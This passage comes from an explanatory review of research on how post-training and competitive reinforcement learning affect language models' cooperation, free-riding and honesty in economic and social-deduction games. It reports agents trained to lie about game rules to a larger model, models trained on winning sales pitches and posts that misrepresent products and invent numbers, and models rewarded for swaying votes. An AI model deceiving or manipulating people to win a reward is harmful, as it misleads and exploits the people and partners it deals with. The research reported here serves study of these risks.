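| Shared resource | Take less | 65% | 31% | 23% |
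| Donation | Pay to benefit the others | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Pay for something everyone gets | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | Join a project that needs partners | 87% | 76% | 78% |

The base models also cooperated more than their successors in a sixth game, about trust. Liu and colleagues then compared these results with games in which the models saw only the last two rounds. Averaged over the six games, seeing more rounds lowered cooperation by 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after SFT and 11 points after the last stage. With more rounds visible, cooperation fell in every family at both later stages but rose slightly in five of the seven base models. In one family, InternLM2, cooperation fell more in the base model than in its successors, by 8 points compared with 2 or 3.

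Seeing more past rounds may harm cooperation because old defections stay visible. If one player defects once, the others see it for two rounds under the short limit and forty under the long one. A model that holds back whenever it sees a defection gives its partners a new reason to hold back too. Liu and colleagues suggest such a spiral as a possible explanation.

The payoffs don't justify the decline in cooperation. In the public goods example, a player who free-rides (takes the benefit without contributing) on two contributors gets 2.2 points once, then 1 point a round if the others stop contributing for good. Contributing is the better choice whenever the chance of another round is at least a third, and in the prompt it is 99 per cent. In the public goods and donation games, the post-trained models cooperated less than the base models and earned fewer points on average.

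Most of the change in cooperation had appeared by the end of SFT, which counts against the idea that rewards destroyed norms the models had learned by imitation. When shown more history, the final versions lost 9.8 more points of cooperation than the base models did, and 6.9 of those points were already present after SFT. The remaining 2.8 points could be chance, given how much the families differ. SFT is itself imitation, so most of the change came from a switch in what the models imitated. A speculative explanation that doesn't involve rewards is that SFT examples mainly show an assistant carrying out requests, so a model trained on them may take the stated aim of earning points more seriously than a model that only continues the text.

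Many of the base models barely responded to the payoffs. Liu and colleagues cut the return on each contributed point from 0.8 to 0.4, which tripled the cost of contributing. Three base models contributed 98 to 100 per cent of the time at either return, Mistral contributed 48 per cent of the time at both, and two others rarely contributed. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the average rate of volunteering among base models fell from 81 to 70 per cent as the cost rose, but two of the seven families account for nearly all of that drop.

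The steady contributors may therefore not have been showing goodwill, an inference that the Traveler's Dilemma supports. Two players each name a claim, for example a whole number from 2 to 9. If the claims match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower amount, and the player who claimed less also takes a bonus from the other. With a bonus of 1.7, two players who both claim 9 get 9 points each, but a player who drops to 8 gets 9.7 and leaves the other with 6.3. Each player gains by claiming just less than the other, which can drive both claims down to 2, so high claims are the cooperative choice.

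In the Traveler's Dilemma, post-training had the opposite effect. On a scale from 0 for the lowest claim to 100 for the highest, the base models averaged 40, the models after SFT 67 and the final versions 62. SmolLM2's base model cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time in all five games in the table, yet its average claim in the Traveler's Dilemma was about 4, close to the most selfish possible. Generosity is unlikely to explain both results, but a habit of choosing a particular answer label, regardless of what it stands for, could.

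If some base models were hardly playing the game, their indifference to history is also less impressive, because contributing 99 per cent of the time regardless of what happens isn't evidence of lasting trust in partners. Part of what post-training added may be the ability to follow the game, including its reasons to defect.

To examine motive, Liu and colleagues also gave all the checkpoints the same invented records of past play and told them either that this was the last round or that another round was 99 per cent likely. In the shared-resource game, the prospect of more rounds increased restraint by 6 points in the base models, 14 after SFT and 25 after the last training stage. This is consistent with post-trained models holding back partly because restraint benefits them later. But in the public goods game, the announcement made almost no difference on average. The models chose without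 writing a rationale this time, and across all stages they still contributed 74 per cent of the time in the last round, when contributing could only lower their score.

A developer who tested only single decisions could miss much of this. In one-shot public goods games, the final versions cooperated 9 percentage points more often than the SFT versions, but over 200 rounds with the longer view, they cooperated 1 point less often.

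### Predicting people and behaving well

A high cooperation rate doesn't make a model human-like, because people often defect. To measure likeness, researchers need records of what people did in the same position.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, used 10,050 such decisions. Some came from people bargaining over money, negotiating a price or deciding whether to believe a seller. The rest came from ten-round games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers tested 120 pairs of open models, each pair a base model and its post-trained successor. They gave each model the rules and the history up to a decision, and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. Each model's score was the correlation between those probabilities and people's choices.

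The base model scored higher in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons. A difference in prompt format can't explain this, because base models still scored higher about five times as often as their successors did when both models in a pair received the same format, even the chat format that only the successor had trained on.

The result reversed in one-shot games. On a separate collection of 2,416 such games, the post-trained model predicted people better than the base model in 57 of 71 pairs. The longer games showed the same reversal between rounds. In bargaining, post-trained models were better at predicting first-round decisions, before the players had any history, in 61 comparisons against 32. Base models were better from the second round on, in 82 comparisons against 4.

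Shapira and colleagues attribute this to post-training, which favours answers that raters approve of, and raters approve of fairness more readily than bluffing or revenge. Raising the probability of approved answers lowers the probability of the rest, as the formula for the KL penalty describes. Once people have a history with each other in a game, they retaliate and bear grudges, so a model that has moved away from such behaviour predicts them less well.

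The word "normative" in the paper's title covers both behaviour that raters approve of and behaviour that game theory recommends. The researchers measured the second kind in the one-shot games, where post-trained models' predictions were closer to the theoretical equilibrium. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, that equilibrium is to defect, so the results do not show that post-training made the models more decent.

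Correlation also ignores the overall level of cooperation. A model that put the chance of cooperation 20 points too low at every decision would score as well as one that was exactly right. The base models' higher scores show that they track when people cooperate better, but not that they would cooperate as often as people do. Another limitation is that the people in the longer games were playing against language models, mostly without knowing it.

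*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on a much wider range of behaviour. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to the participants' actual responses. Post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison, whether the added training was for following instructions, reasoning or processing images.

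The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction training and 0.14 for reasoning training. But in the Qwen family, the difference for instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models became better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues checked whether post-trained models were merely overconfident. Overconfidence alone would not have made their most likely answer match people's less often than before, but it did match less often.

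Most of this is weak evidence about norms. In one of the experiments, participants judged whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were English words, and the largest gaps were in tasks about language and reasoning. The study is more useful as evidence about what causes the gaps. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the dataset. It predicted people better than it had before fine-tuning, by 0.28 standard deviations, even on new kinds of task. So further training does not have to make a model less human-like, and the effect depends on what developers train it to produce.

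Behaving like people is also different from treating them well. If 60 per cent of people retaliate when a partner cheats them, the best predictor gives retaliation a probability of 60 per cent. A model that always forgives would give retaliation a probability of almost zero and do badly on these tests, even though many people would rather deal with that model. A model that predicts people perfectly could also use its predictions to exploit them. The two studies support the view that pretraining passes on patterns of human conduct, including grudges, and that current post-training weakens some of them. Neither study measures whether the conduct that replaces them is better.

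A model can react strongly to history without reacting as people do, so these results don't necessarily conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, whose post-trained models reacted more strongly to history than the base models did. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment with people in which cooperation was highest when players could see a moderate amount of history, rather than the least or the most.

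### Reasoning models and free-riding

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and developers use RL to make that reasoning more effective. Two studies from 2025 found that such models often free-ride.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a one-shot public goods game with four players. Each starts with 100 points and keeps them or contributes them to a pool, which is doubled and split equally. A contributor gets back only 50 of their own 100 points, but if everyone contributes, each ends up with 200. The table shows how often models from four companies contributed in 100 trials.

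| Company | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96% | o1: 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 23% | R1: 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on: 93% |

OpenAI's o1 was also less likely than GPT-4o to give up points to punish someone who had taken points from a third player, doing so 59 per cent of the time compared with 98 per cent. DeepSeek's reasoning model, however, punished slightly more often than its non-reasoning counterpart.

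Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o earned about five times as much as groups made up entirely of o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but GPT-4o contributed less and less as the game went on. In groups with two of each model, cooperation fell from about 58 per cent at the start to below 50 at the end.

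In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues gave models a chance to enforce a norm. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each round, every player received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups, only one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. In an earlier experiment with the same design, people contributed an average of 18.3 tokens and nearly all ended up in the group with punishment.

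Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens and almost always chose the group with sanctions. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens and chose that group only 28 per cent of the time. It contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69 per cent of its decisions. But o3-mini, a later reasoning model, contributed about half its tokens at its low and medium effort settings and rarely free-rode. At high effort it free-rode 30 per cent of the time, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run at that setting.

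Even the most cooperative models enforced cooperation differently from people, so a model could match the human contribution rate without punishing and rewarding as people did. Human players punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while Llama-3.3-70B punished about once for every 17 rewards.

Both studies tested models from 2024 and early 2025, which the companies have since replaced several times, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The wide gap in cooperation between companies' models, described earlier, is another reason to be wary of generalizing about all reasoning models. A newer benchmark, CoopEval (Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), instead compares ways of sustaining cooperation between language models, including repeated play, reputation, mediators and contracts.

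### What causes the free-riding

The best evidence that deliberation can cause free-riding comes from Li and Shirado's experiments with GPT-4o, in which they changed only the prompt. When they asked the model to reason in 15 steps before choosing, its contribution rate fell from 96 to 33 per cent. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half. In one example, the last step the model listed was to ensure its self-interest, which the prompt had not mentioned.

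Deliberation doesn't always have this effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed almost as often with thinking turned on, and DeepSeek-V3 contributed little even without extended reasoning. Deliberation seems to bring out considerations that already influence a model, and these differ between models.

Some of the selfishness in reasoning models may come from people. Li and Shirado took the phrase "calculated greed" from a 2012 study in which people who decided quickly gave more than people who took their time. Other researchers dispute how to interpret that finding. If deliberation does make people less generous, a model that becomes selfish when it calculates could be following a human pattern. Li and Shirado also suggest that reasoning methods carry over a zero-sum approach from poker programs. This is less convincing, because a technique's history doesn't determine the goals of the models that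 use it.

The effect of reward training is harder to isolate. GPT-4o and o1 probably differ in many ways besides RL, and Li and Shirado had to assume that paired models share a common foundation. Liu and colleagues could isolate the effect better with Nemotron-Cascade, a model family with seven published checkpoints. With 40 rounds visible, its average cooperation across six games fell from 54 per cent in the base model to 46 after SFT and 39 after training on human approval. It then rose to 56 per cent after training that rewarded following instructions, and stayed between 54 and 58 per cent through three further stages that rewarded mathematics, programming and software repair.

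Rewards for correct answers didn't produce free-riding in this family. But in DeepSeekMath, a model built for mathematics, contributions in the public goods game fell from about 36 per cent after SFT to 4 per cent after RL. RL on technical problems therefore doesn't always make a model selfish, but the two families differ in their base models, example answers and rewards, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

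The models may also free-ride because they recognise the game as a standard exercise. Both 2025 studies openly described the situation as a game with points or tokens. Economics textbooks discuss this game at length and give free-riding as the rational choice in a single round. A model that has learned to give correct answers might treat the prompt as an exam question. Li and Shirado had a similar worry about the repeated version, so they didn't tell the models there would be more rounds, in case the models had learned that cooperation gives better results in repeated games.

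Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote the game as a story for two of their models. Llama-3.3-70B still largely cooperated and o1-mini still largely defected, which counts against the exam explanation for o1-mini. However, a model may recognise the same payoffs in a story. A stricter test would give one model the same trade-off both as a game and as part of ordinary work, such as sharing a limited budget of computing time with other agents, and run each version with reasoning on and off. If the model free-rode only in the game, it would probably be giving the textbook answer. If it also took more than its share of the computing time, but only with reasoning on, deliberation would be the more likely cause.

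## Language models trained to compete

The reasoning models free-rode even though nobody had trained them to beat other players. A company might deliberately train a model to do that, because a model that wins more bargains, customers or votes is worth money. Researchers have trained small language models to compete after pretraining and ordinary post-training, then looked at which earlier habits the models kept.

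### Three games about sharing

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses three two-player games, each ten rounds long. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs given earlier. The prompt labels the moves A and B and never names the game, because the models' training data probably included descriptions of it. In another game, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players can see all the values. Each player claims some of the items, and if the two claims total more than the number available, each player gets a share in proportion to its claim.

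Trust-and-Split, which the researchers designed, has the same rule for claims but uses only coins and hides what they are worth. In each round, the players privately receive rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other player values each at 1 point. Neither can tell from its own hand whether it has won. Each sends the other one message in its own words, and then both claim a number of coins at the same time. Before the next round, the game reveals both hands and both claims, so each player can tell whether the other lied.

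The players do best overall if they report their hands honestly and let the winner take all the coins. The winner then gets 100 points and the loser nothing. Each wins about half the time, so both average 50 points a round. If both always claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. A player with the losing hand gains 5 points by claiming everything, and its partner loses 50.

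Copies of each model played each other, and reinforcement learning made a model's messages and claims more likely when it scored more than it had in other plays of the same game. The models were 4 to 8 billion parameter versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma. All of them ended up greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their scores started above the score for constant defection and gradually fell to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models did better for a while before collapsing, while the Llama and Gemma models began badly and moved directly to claiming everything.

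Independent learners that start from random moves also end up defecting, for the reasons described earlier. Human text and post-training made these models more cooperative at the start, at least in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the training that followed did little to keep them cooperative. The KL penalty's coefficient was zero in that game and only 0.001 in the other two. A stronger penalty might have preserved more of the models' original behaviour, but Piche and colleagues don't report trying one.

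### Honest messages and greedy claims

In Trust-and-Split, the agents trained against copies of themselves were honest but uncooperative. They told each other which hand they held, then claimed all ten coins anyway.

The models can hardly have learned this honesty from the rewards. If a partner claims all ten coins whatever message it receives, a model earns the same whether it lies or tells the truth. That is probably why training did not change their messages, and why a habit from their earlier training survived.

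A language model learned to lie when lying earned it more reward. Piche and colleagues trained an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, which they kept frozen and ran at low reasoning effort. The agent did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to earn more while GPT-OSS-120B earned less, and the gap kept growing. It sometimes misstated the rules. For example, when it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, it would say that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. In a conversation the paper reproduces, its reasoning dealt with arithmetic and not with whether the agent might be deceiving it.

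A lie like this harms the partner far more than it helps the agent. Suppose GPT-OSS-120B has a winning hand and would have claimed all ten coins, but the lie persuades it to claim none. The agent's payoff rises from 5 points to 10, while GPT-OSS-120B's falls from 50 to 0. The agent's reward doesn't include its partner's loss.

An agent that trained against OpenAI's GPT-5 nano learned a similar trick, although the researchers ran that experiment only once. The partner could not learn in this experiment or in the earlier one on bargaining over hats and books, so both are weak evidence about rivals that adapt to each other. This experiment is better evidence about what happens when a company trains an agent against another company's finished model, which stays the same until its next update.

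### A training rule that favours reciprocity

Opponent shaping produced cooperation between small agents, but the computation LOLA requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. Piche and colleagues instead adapted Advantage Alignment, a less compute-intensive method developed for small networks.

An agent's advantage in a round is how much more it scores from that round onwards than it does in other plays of the same game. Ordinary RL uses this number to decide how strongly to encourage a move, or to discourage it if the number is negative. For agent 1 in round t, Advantage Alignment replaces the advantage A¹ₜ with

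A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

The superscripts 1 and 2 mark which agent an advantage belongs to. A²ₜ is positive if the partner did better than usual in round t. The sum covers every round k before t and measures how well the game had been going for agent 1. The factor γ, a number slightly below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. The coefficient β sets the strength of the whole added term, and setting it to zero leaves only ordinary RL.

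Suppose that β is 1, γ is 0.9, and the only earlier round went well for agent 1, with an advantage of 2. The sum is then 1.8. Agent 1 now makes a generous move, which has an advantage of −1 for itself and 3 for its partner. Ordinary RL would make this move less likely. The added term is 0.9 × 3 × 1.8, or about 4.9, so the total is 3.9 and the move becomes more likely. If the earlier round had gone badly, with an advantage of −2, the total would be −5.9, and agent 1 would learn to make the move less often.

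The formula assumes that the partner chooses an action more often when it expects a larger long-term gain from it. An agent that repays good treatment makes such treatment more profitable for its partner, so a partner that is learning will treat the agent well more often.

Piche and colleagues also had the agent play about half its games against earlier versions of itself, but without the added term, every run still became greedy. Weis and colleagues had got cooperation from ordinary RL with varied opponents, but those opponents included simple strategies chosen at random, which probably differ from one another much more than a model's earlier versions do.

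The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The greedy agents trained on their own scores, and the cooperative agents trained on the sum of both players' scores.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
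| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The purely cooperative agents did very well together, but greedy agents took advantage of them. The Advantage Alignment agents got much of the benefit of cooperation when they played each other and lost little to greedy partners. In one game, an agent claimed everything after its partner had been greedy, then went back to sharing when the partner did. The researchers also froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new agents to score as much as possible against them. The new agents learned to cooperate, whereas the same training against GPT-OSS-120B had produced an agent that cheated.

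The average of 41.6 includes two of the eight training runs in which the agents became greedy anyway. If those two pairs scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. The greedy runs may also explain why the Advantage Alignment agents seem to take advantage of cooperators. If the agents from those runs did as well against cooperators as ordinary greedy agents do, then in the other six runs the agents and the cooperators both averaged about 43. In the game with hats and books, however, the agents averaged 134 points to the cooperators' 103, a gap too wide for two greedy runs to explain. In that game, at least, the agents took more from a partner that never retaliated, so their restraint seems to depend partly on the threat of retaliation.

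The method did not work with Olmo 3 7B, a model from another family. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. Piche and colleagues had kept the settings they chose for Qwen, so better settings might have helped. Even for Qwen, β must be chosen carefully. If it is too large, an agent can raise the added term by doing badly itself, since the product of two negative numbers is positive. Training also requires both agents' scores, which a developer has in self-play but may not have when the partner belongs to someone else.

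### Moral rewards after selfish ones

A developer could also reward the norm itself. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tried this with Gemma2-2b-it, a model of about 2 billion parameters. It played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points instead of the usual 5. The model saw only the previous round and was prompted to get the highest possible score. In some runs, its reward was its own points. In others, the reward was either the two players' combined points or a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, with points ignored.

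The model's reward for each move was only its own points from that round, and it learned to defect, even against a partner playing tit-for-tat. This may be because the reward did not include the points that cooperating would have earned in later rounds.

In some runs, Tennant and colleagues replaced the selfish reward with a moral one halfway through training. These models unlearned their selfish strategy "to some extent". They cooperated more, but during training they still cooperated less than models that had received moral rewards throughout. In later tests, the two groups played similarly. The new reward had changed the models' behavior even though their instructions were still to get the highest score.

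The models learned something cruder than a moral principle. In four other games, with new names for the moves, the model trained on the fine still almost never defected against a cooperator. The model trained on combined points always cooperated, even in games where this lowered the combined total. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two names used in training, the models' behaviour changed, so they had partly learned to prefer a word.

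The experiment shows that a developer can partly reverse selfish training in a small model by rewarding a norm that is easy to state and check. In a game with two moves, a program can spot every defection against a cooperator, but misleading statements in ordinary language are much harder to detect.

### Writing for simulated audiences

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition in ordinary language. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. The prompts included an instruction to stay faithful to the information supplied. Each model wrote competing versions for each product, candidate or story, and 20 simulated readers chose between them.

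GPT-4o-mini simulated all the readers from short biographies, some of which described fictional characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the version that most readers preferred. In a second variant, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. The model learns by imitation, but it imitates its own winning messages, so the training favours whatever wins, much as a reward would.

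El and Zou used GPT-4o to check messages from before and after training, on 1,024 new products, candidates and stories. These are the shares of messages it flagged for the variant that used the readers' comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
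| Elections: numbers not in the source | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: encouraging harm | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Social media: numbers not in the source | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, and the trained models won more often than the originals. El and Zou call this trade "Moloch's Bargain" and say that competition consistently erodes alignment, meaning a model's good conduct.

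The paper's abstract gives relative increases, which sound much larger than the changes in the table. It reports Qwen's rise from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent as "188.6% more disinformation", although this is about three more posts in every hundred. The "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is Llama's rise from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, or about three more pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two checks it flagged the same share before and after training. The abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3 per cent increase in sales, but that increase comes from the variant without readers' comments, where misrepresentation rose by only 5.7 per cent.

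"Disinformation" is also a strong word for what GPT-4o looked for, which was any number missing from the source. In one example, a post said a bombing in Quetta had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. That is an error, but it may be careless copying, and it's hard to see how it would have won the post more readers. A clearer case is the pitch that described a watch case as silicone when the product description never mentioned the material.

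Llama's social media posts are an exception to the general claim. Readers preferred the posts more often after training, but the share containing invented numbers fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers based on demographic profiles, such as a 27-year-old man in a city with a low income. The trained models again beat the originals, on average by at least as much as before, but misconduct changed less consistently. Averaged over both models and both variants, misrepresentation rose by 18 per cent and populist language by 19 per cent. Invented numbers in campaign statements stayed level, and encouragement of harm fell by about 6 per cent. El and Zou conclude that the strength of the effect depends on the audience and the kind of misconduct.

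On average, training on messages selected for their appeal made two small models somewhat more likely to exaggerate and use populist language, even though they were instructed to stay faithful. This result is too narrow to establish a general trade-off between winning and honesty. The experiment also had no comparison model trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change may come from the extra fine-tuning rather than from competition.

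The experiment may understate the effect in a real market because the training was mild. Each model made only one pass through its winning messages, and a company that kept repeating the process might see larger changes. The experiment may also overstate the effect, because the simulated readers couldn't check claims and never dealt with the same seller twice, so a false claim could win a sale with no later penalty. El and Zou acknowledge that real people may recognise invented claims and penalise them. In a survey, people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent), but they didn't buy anything, so they couldn't find out whether a product matched its description.

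Some companies already restrict this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election data as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media data.

### Games with hidden roles

Each sales pitch is judged separately, but many contests are decided by moves made long before the end. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which players hide their roles and reach group decisions through discussion. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves. They kill other players at night, and by day everyone talks and votes on whom to expel. In Avalon, players secretly belong to a good or an evil side, and they propose and vote on teams for missions. If the evil side fails to win through the missions, its Assassin can still win by working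 out which player is Merlin.

The researchers first trained one player in each of six such games with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, while models that weren't learning played the other roles. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at 0.88 but ended at about 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. In most of the other games, the trained player made little lasting improvement.

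The final result of these games is a poor training signal because every move in a game gets the same reward. A player may argue well and lose because a teammate votes foolishly, or blunder and still win. Training then discourages the good moves in the first case and reinforces the bad ones in the second.

The Assassin in Avalon was an exception. A model that always played that role improved steadily, even though it was still rewarded only for winning. The Assassin's success depends largely on one guess at the end of the game. The model learned to concentrate on identifying Merlin and to say very little, often just agreeing with the others.

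Rewards for particular skills worked better. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for identifying which side each player was on in Avalon, its accuracy rose from about 55 to 78 per cent. The largest gains came late in the game, when the model had more evidence.

Language models were trained to influence other players by playing the Minion in a short version of Werewolf. The Minion knows who the wolf is and wins if the wolf escapes. The model picked another player to blame, and its reward depended on whether the others voted for that player and spared the wolf. The rate at which the others voted for the chosen target rose by 28.7 per cent for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, but by only 2.1 per cent for Qwen3-4B.

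Swaying votes on the teams in Avalon was easier to learn, and all five models improved by 10.6 to 21.3 per cent. The researchers measured how far the trained model's message moved the other players' votes by having them vote before and after reading it.

Influence helps only if a player knows where to direct it. In Werewolf, a villager who persuades people without knowing who the wolves are may get an innocent player expelled. Before any training, Zhang and colleagues tested prompts on Qwen3-4B when it played the villagers. Asking it to plan its influence on others cut its win rate from 21 to 12 per cent, but asking it to work out the hidden roles as well raised the rate to 34 per cent.

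The researchers then trained all the players on one side together, rewarding them for reading others and influencing votes but not for winning. In nine-player Werewolf, the trained side's win rate rose from about 10 per cent to 95 per cent or more. The reward also covered intermediate successes such as expelling an opponent, which is how villagers win, so this rise is less surprising than it sounds. But the trained villagers also won between 72 and 96 per cent of their games against nine other models playing the wolves, including some much larger ones.

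Blinded raters scored the trained villagers 2.4 out of 5 for strategy, compared with 1.2 for untrained ones. Scores for humanlike play rose less, from 1.6 to 2.0, and that difference could be due to chance. The trained models still repeated accusations and changed their suspicions abruptly. The preprint describes the raters as people but also discusses an overlap between an evaluator and one of the opposing models, so a language model may have supplied some of the ratings.

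These experiments suggest that not every competition easily turns a language model into a manipulator. Most of the models learned little when they had only wins and losses to learn from. But they did learn to sway others when a reward came soon after each attempt, and the other experiments fit this pattern. In Trust-and-Split, the coins arrived right after the message, and each of El and Zou's pitches had its own vote. Businesses have many such signals, since a seller can count the sales from each message.

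A model can also be skilled at these games without being indifferent to norms. The Minion's lies are part of the game, like bluffs in poker, and the villagers learned to persuade others of something true. But Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding persuasion can make a model more influential without making what it says any truer. They suggest that developers limit such rewards by also requiring truthfulness and consent.

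### From small models to large ones

The models trained to compete in these studies had between 2 and 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the larger systems that leading companies build.

A larger model might more easily learn to manipulate. Rewards can strengthen only what a model sometimes does, and a more capable model is more likely to produce a lie that works. It may also learn more when only winning is rewarded. If a player makes few blunders, it wins or loses mostly because of its tactics, so the result is better evidence of which tactics to keep.

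Larger models may also have habits that are harder to change. OpenAI's trait-trained model, described earlier, kept most of its good conduct on general questions after researchers fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. None of the competition experiments started with a trait-trained model, so they can't show how long such habits would last if breaking them won more sales.

In Trust-and-Split, the agent cheated GPT-OSS-120B even though this partner was about 17 times as large and surely able to recognize that scissors don't beat rock. GPT-OSS-120B might have objected at higher reasoning effort, but Piche and colleagues tested it only at low effort.

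Frontier models can compete ruthlessly, as Anthropic's Mythos did in the simulated market mentioned earlier. But a test of one finished model can't show whether its rewards or its pretraining produced that conduct. The experiments on small models are more useful here because they compare the same model before and after competitive training.

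## Which training route future systems will take

Every model in the competition experiments had learned from human text before it learned from rewards. Developers can give more weight to either kind of training, and their choice will affect how much human conduct remains in the systems people deal with.

Some future systems may still rely mostly on imitation, because human text covers a huge variety of tasks and nobody has to define success for each one. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton say this breadth is why most researchers abandoned agents that learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. But Silver and Sutton, both pioneers of reinforcement learning, argue that imitation is nearing its limit. They say developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the text that could improve a strong model, and that no text contains a theorem people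 have yet to discover.

Developers can also keep pretraining and add more and more RL, as the leading companies now do. Rewards can improve a model wherever software can check the result, even if nobody has written a better answer for the model to copy. This suits companies that want to sell agents that can finish long jobs on a computer.

The most radical option is to let agents learn mainly from the results of their own actions, with little or no human data. AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way. Supporters hope that an agent trained without human examples will also be free of human limits.

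### How much reinforcement learning, and of what kind

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run RL at the scale of pretraining. A commenter on Byrnes's essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* cited the growing share of RL as an objection to his view that language models owe their abilities almost entirely to pretraining. Another asked whether he would change his mind if RL came to dominate training and models still weren't psychopathic. Byrnes replied that using far more compute for RL than for pretraining is very different from reducing the influence of pretraining to almost nothing.

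A training stage's share of the computing can differ from its influence on the model because rewards carry little information. When a model learns to predict a text of 1,000 tokens, it is given the correct token at every position. When it writes 1,000 tokens itself and a program reports only whether the answer passed, it gets at most 1 bit of information for the whole answer.

As the earlier arithmetic showed, a few bits can greatly affect norms. RL's share of computing is therefore a poor guide to how much human conduct survives, and knowing what developers reward is more useful.

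Two self-play methods from 2025 differ in how closely they resemble social competition. In *Absolute Zero*, a language model invents programming problems and tries to solve them, while other software runs the code to check the answers. The model needs no problems written by people, but it has nobody to cheat or cooperate with. *SPIRAL* comes closer to social competition because it trains a model against copies of itself in zero-sum games, including a simplified poker and a simple negotiation game, to improve its general reasoning. Since bluffing can help a player win at poker, this training could reward deception along with reasoning. Both methods start from a model that has already learned from human text.

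More RL therefore need not mean more social competition. A company could triple its RL on code and mathematics without giving a model a partner to exploit. But a model that learns bad habits on tests may carry them into how it treats people, as seemed to happen in the experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues.

### The bet on experience

Silver and Sutton expect the data that agents generate for themselves to far exceed human data eventually. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind theorem-proving program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using software to check them, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

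Silver and Sutton propose agents that would learn for months or years instead of starting over with each conversation. The agents' rewards would come from measured results rather than an expert's opinion of a plan. An expert who only reads a recipe may reject a cake that would have tasted good, but someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted. Silver and Sutton list more than twenty possible reward signals, including exam results, profit, sales and likes.

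They also want agents to move beyond human ways of reasoning. They write that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and only contact with the real world could have corrected it. This is a good argument about physics, but it doesn't carry over to norms, because experience can teach an agent whether a lie worked but not that lying is wrong.

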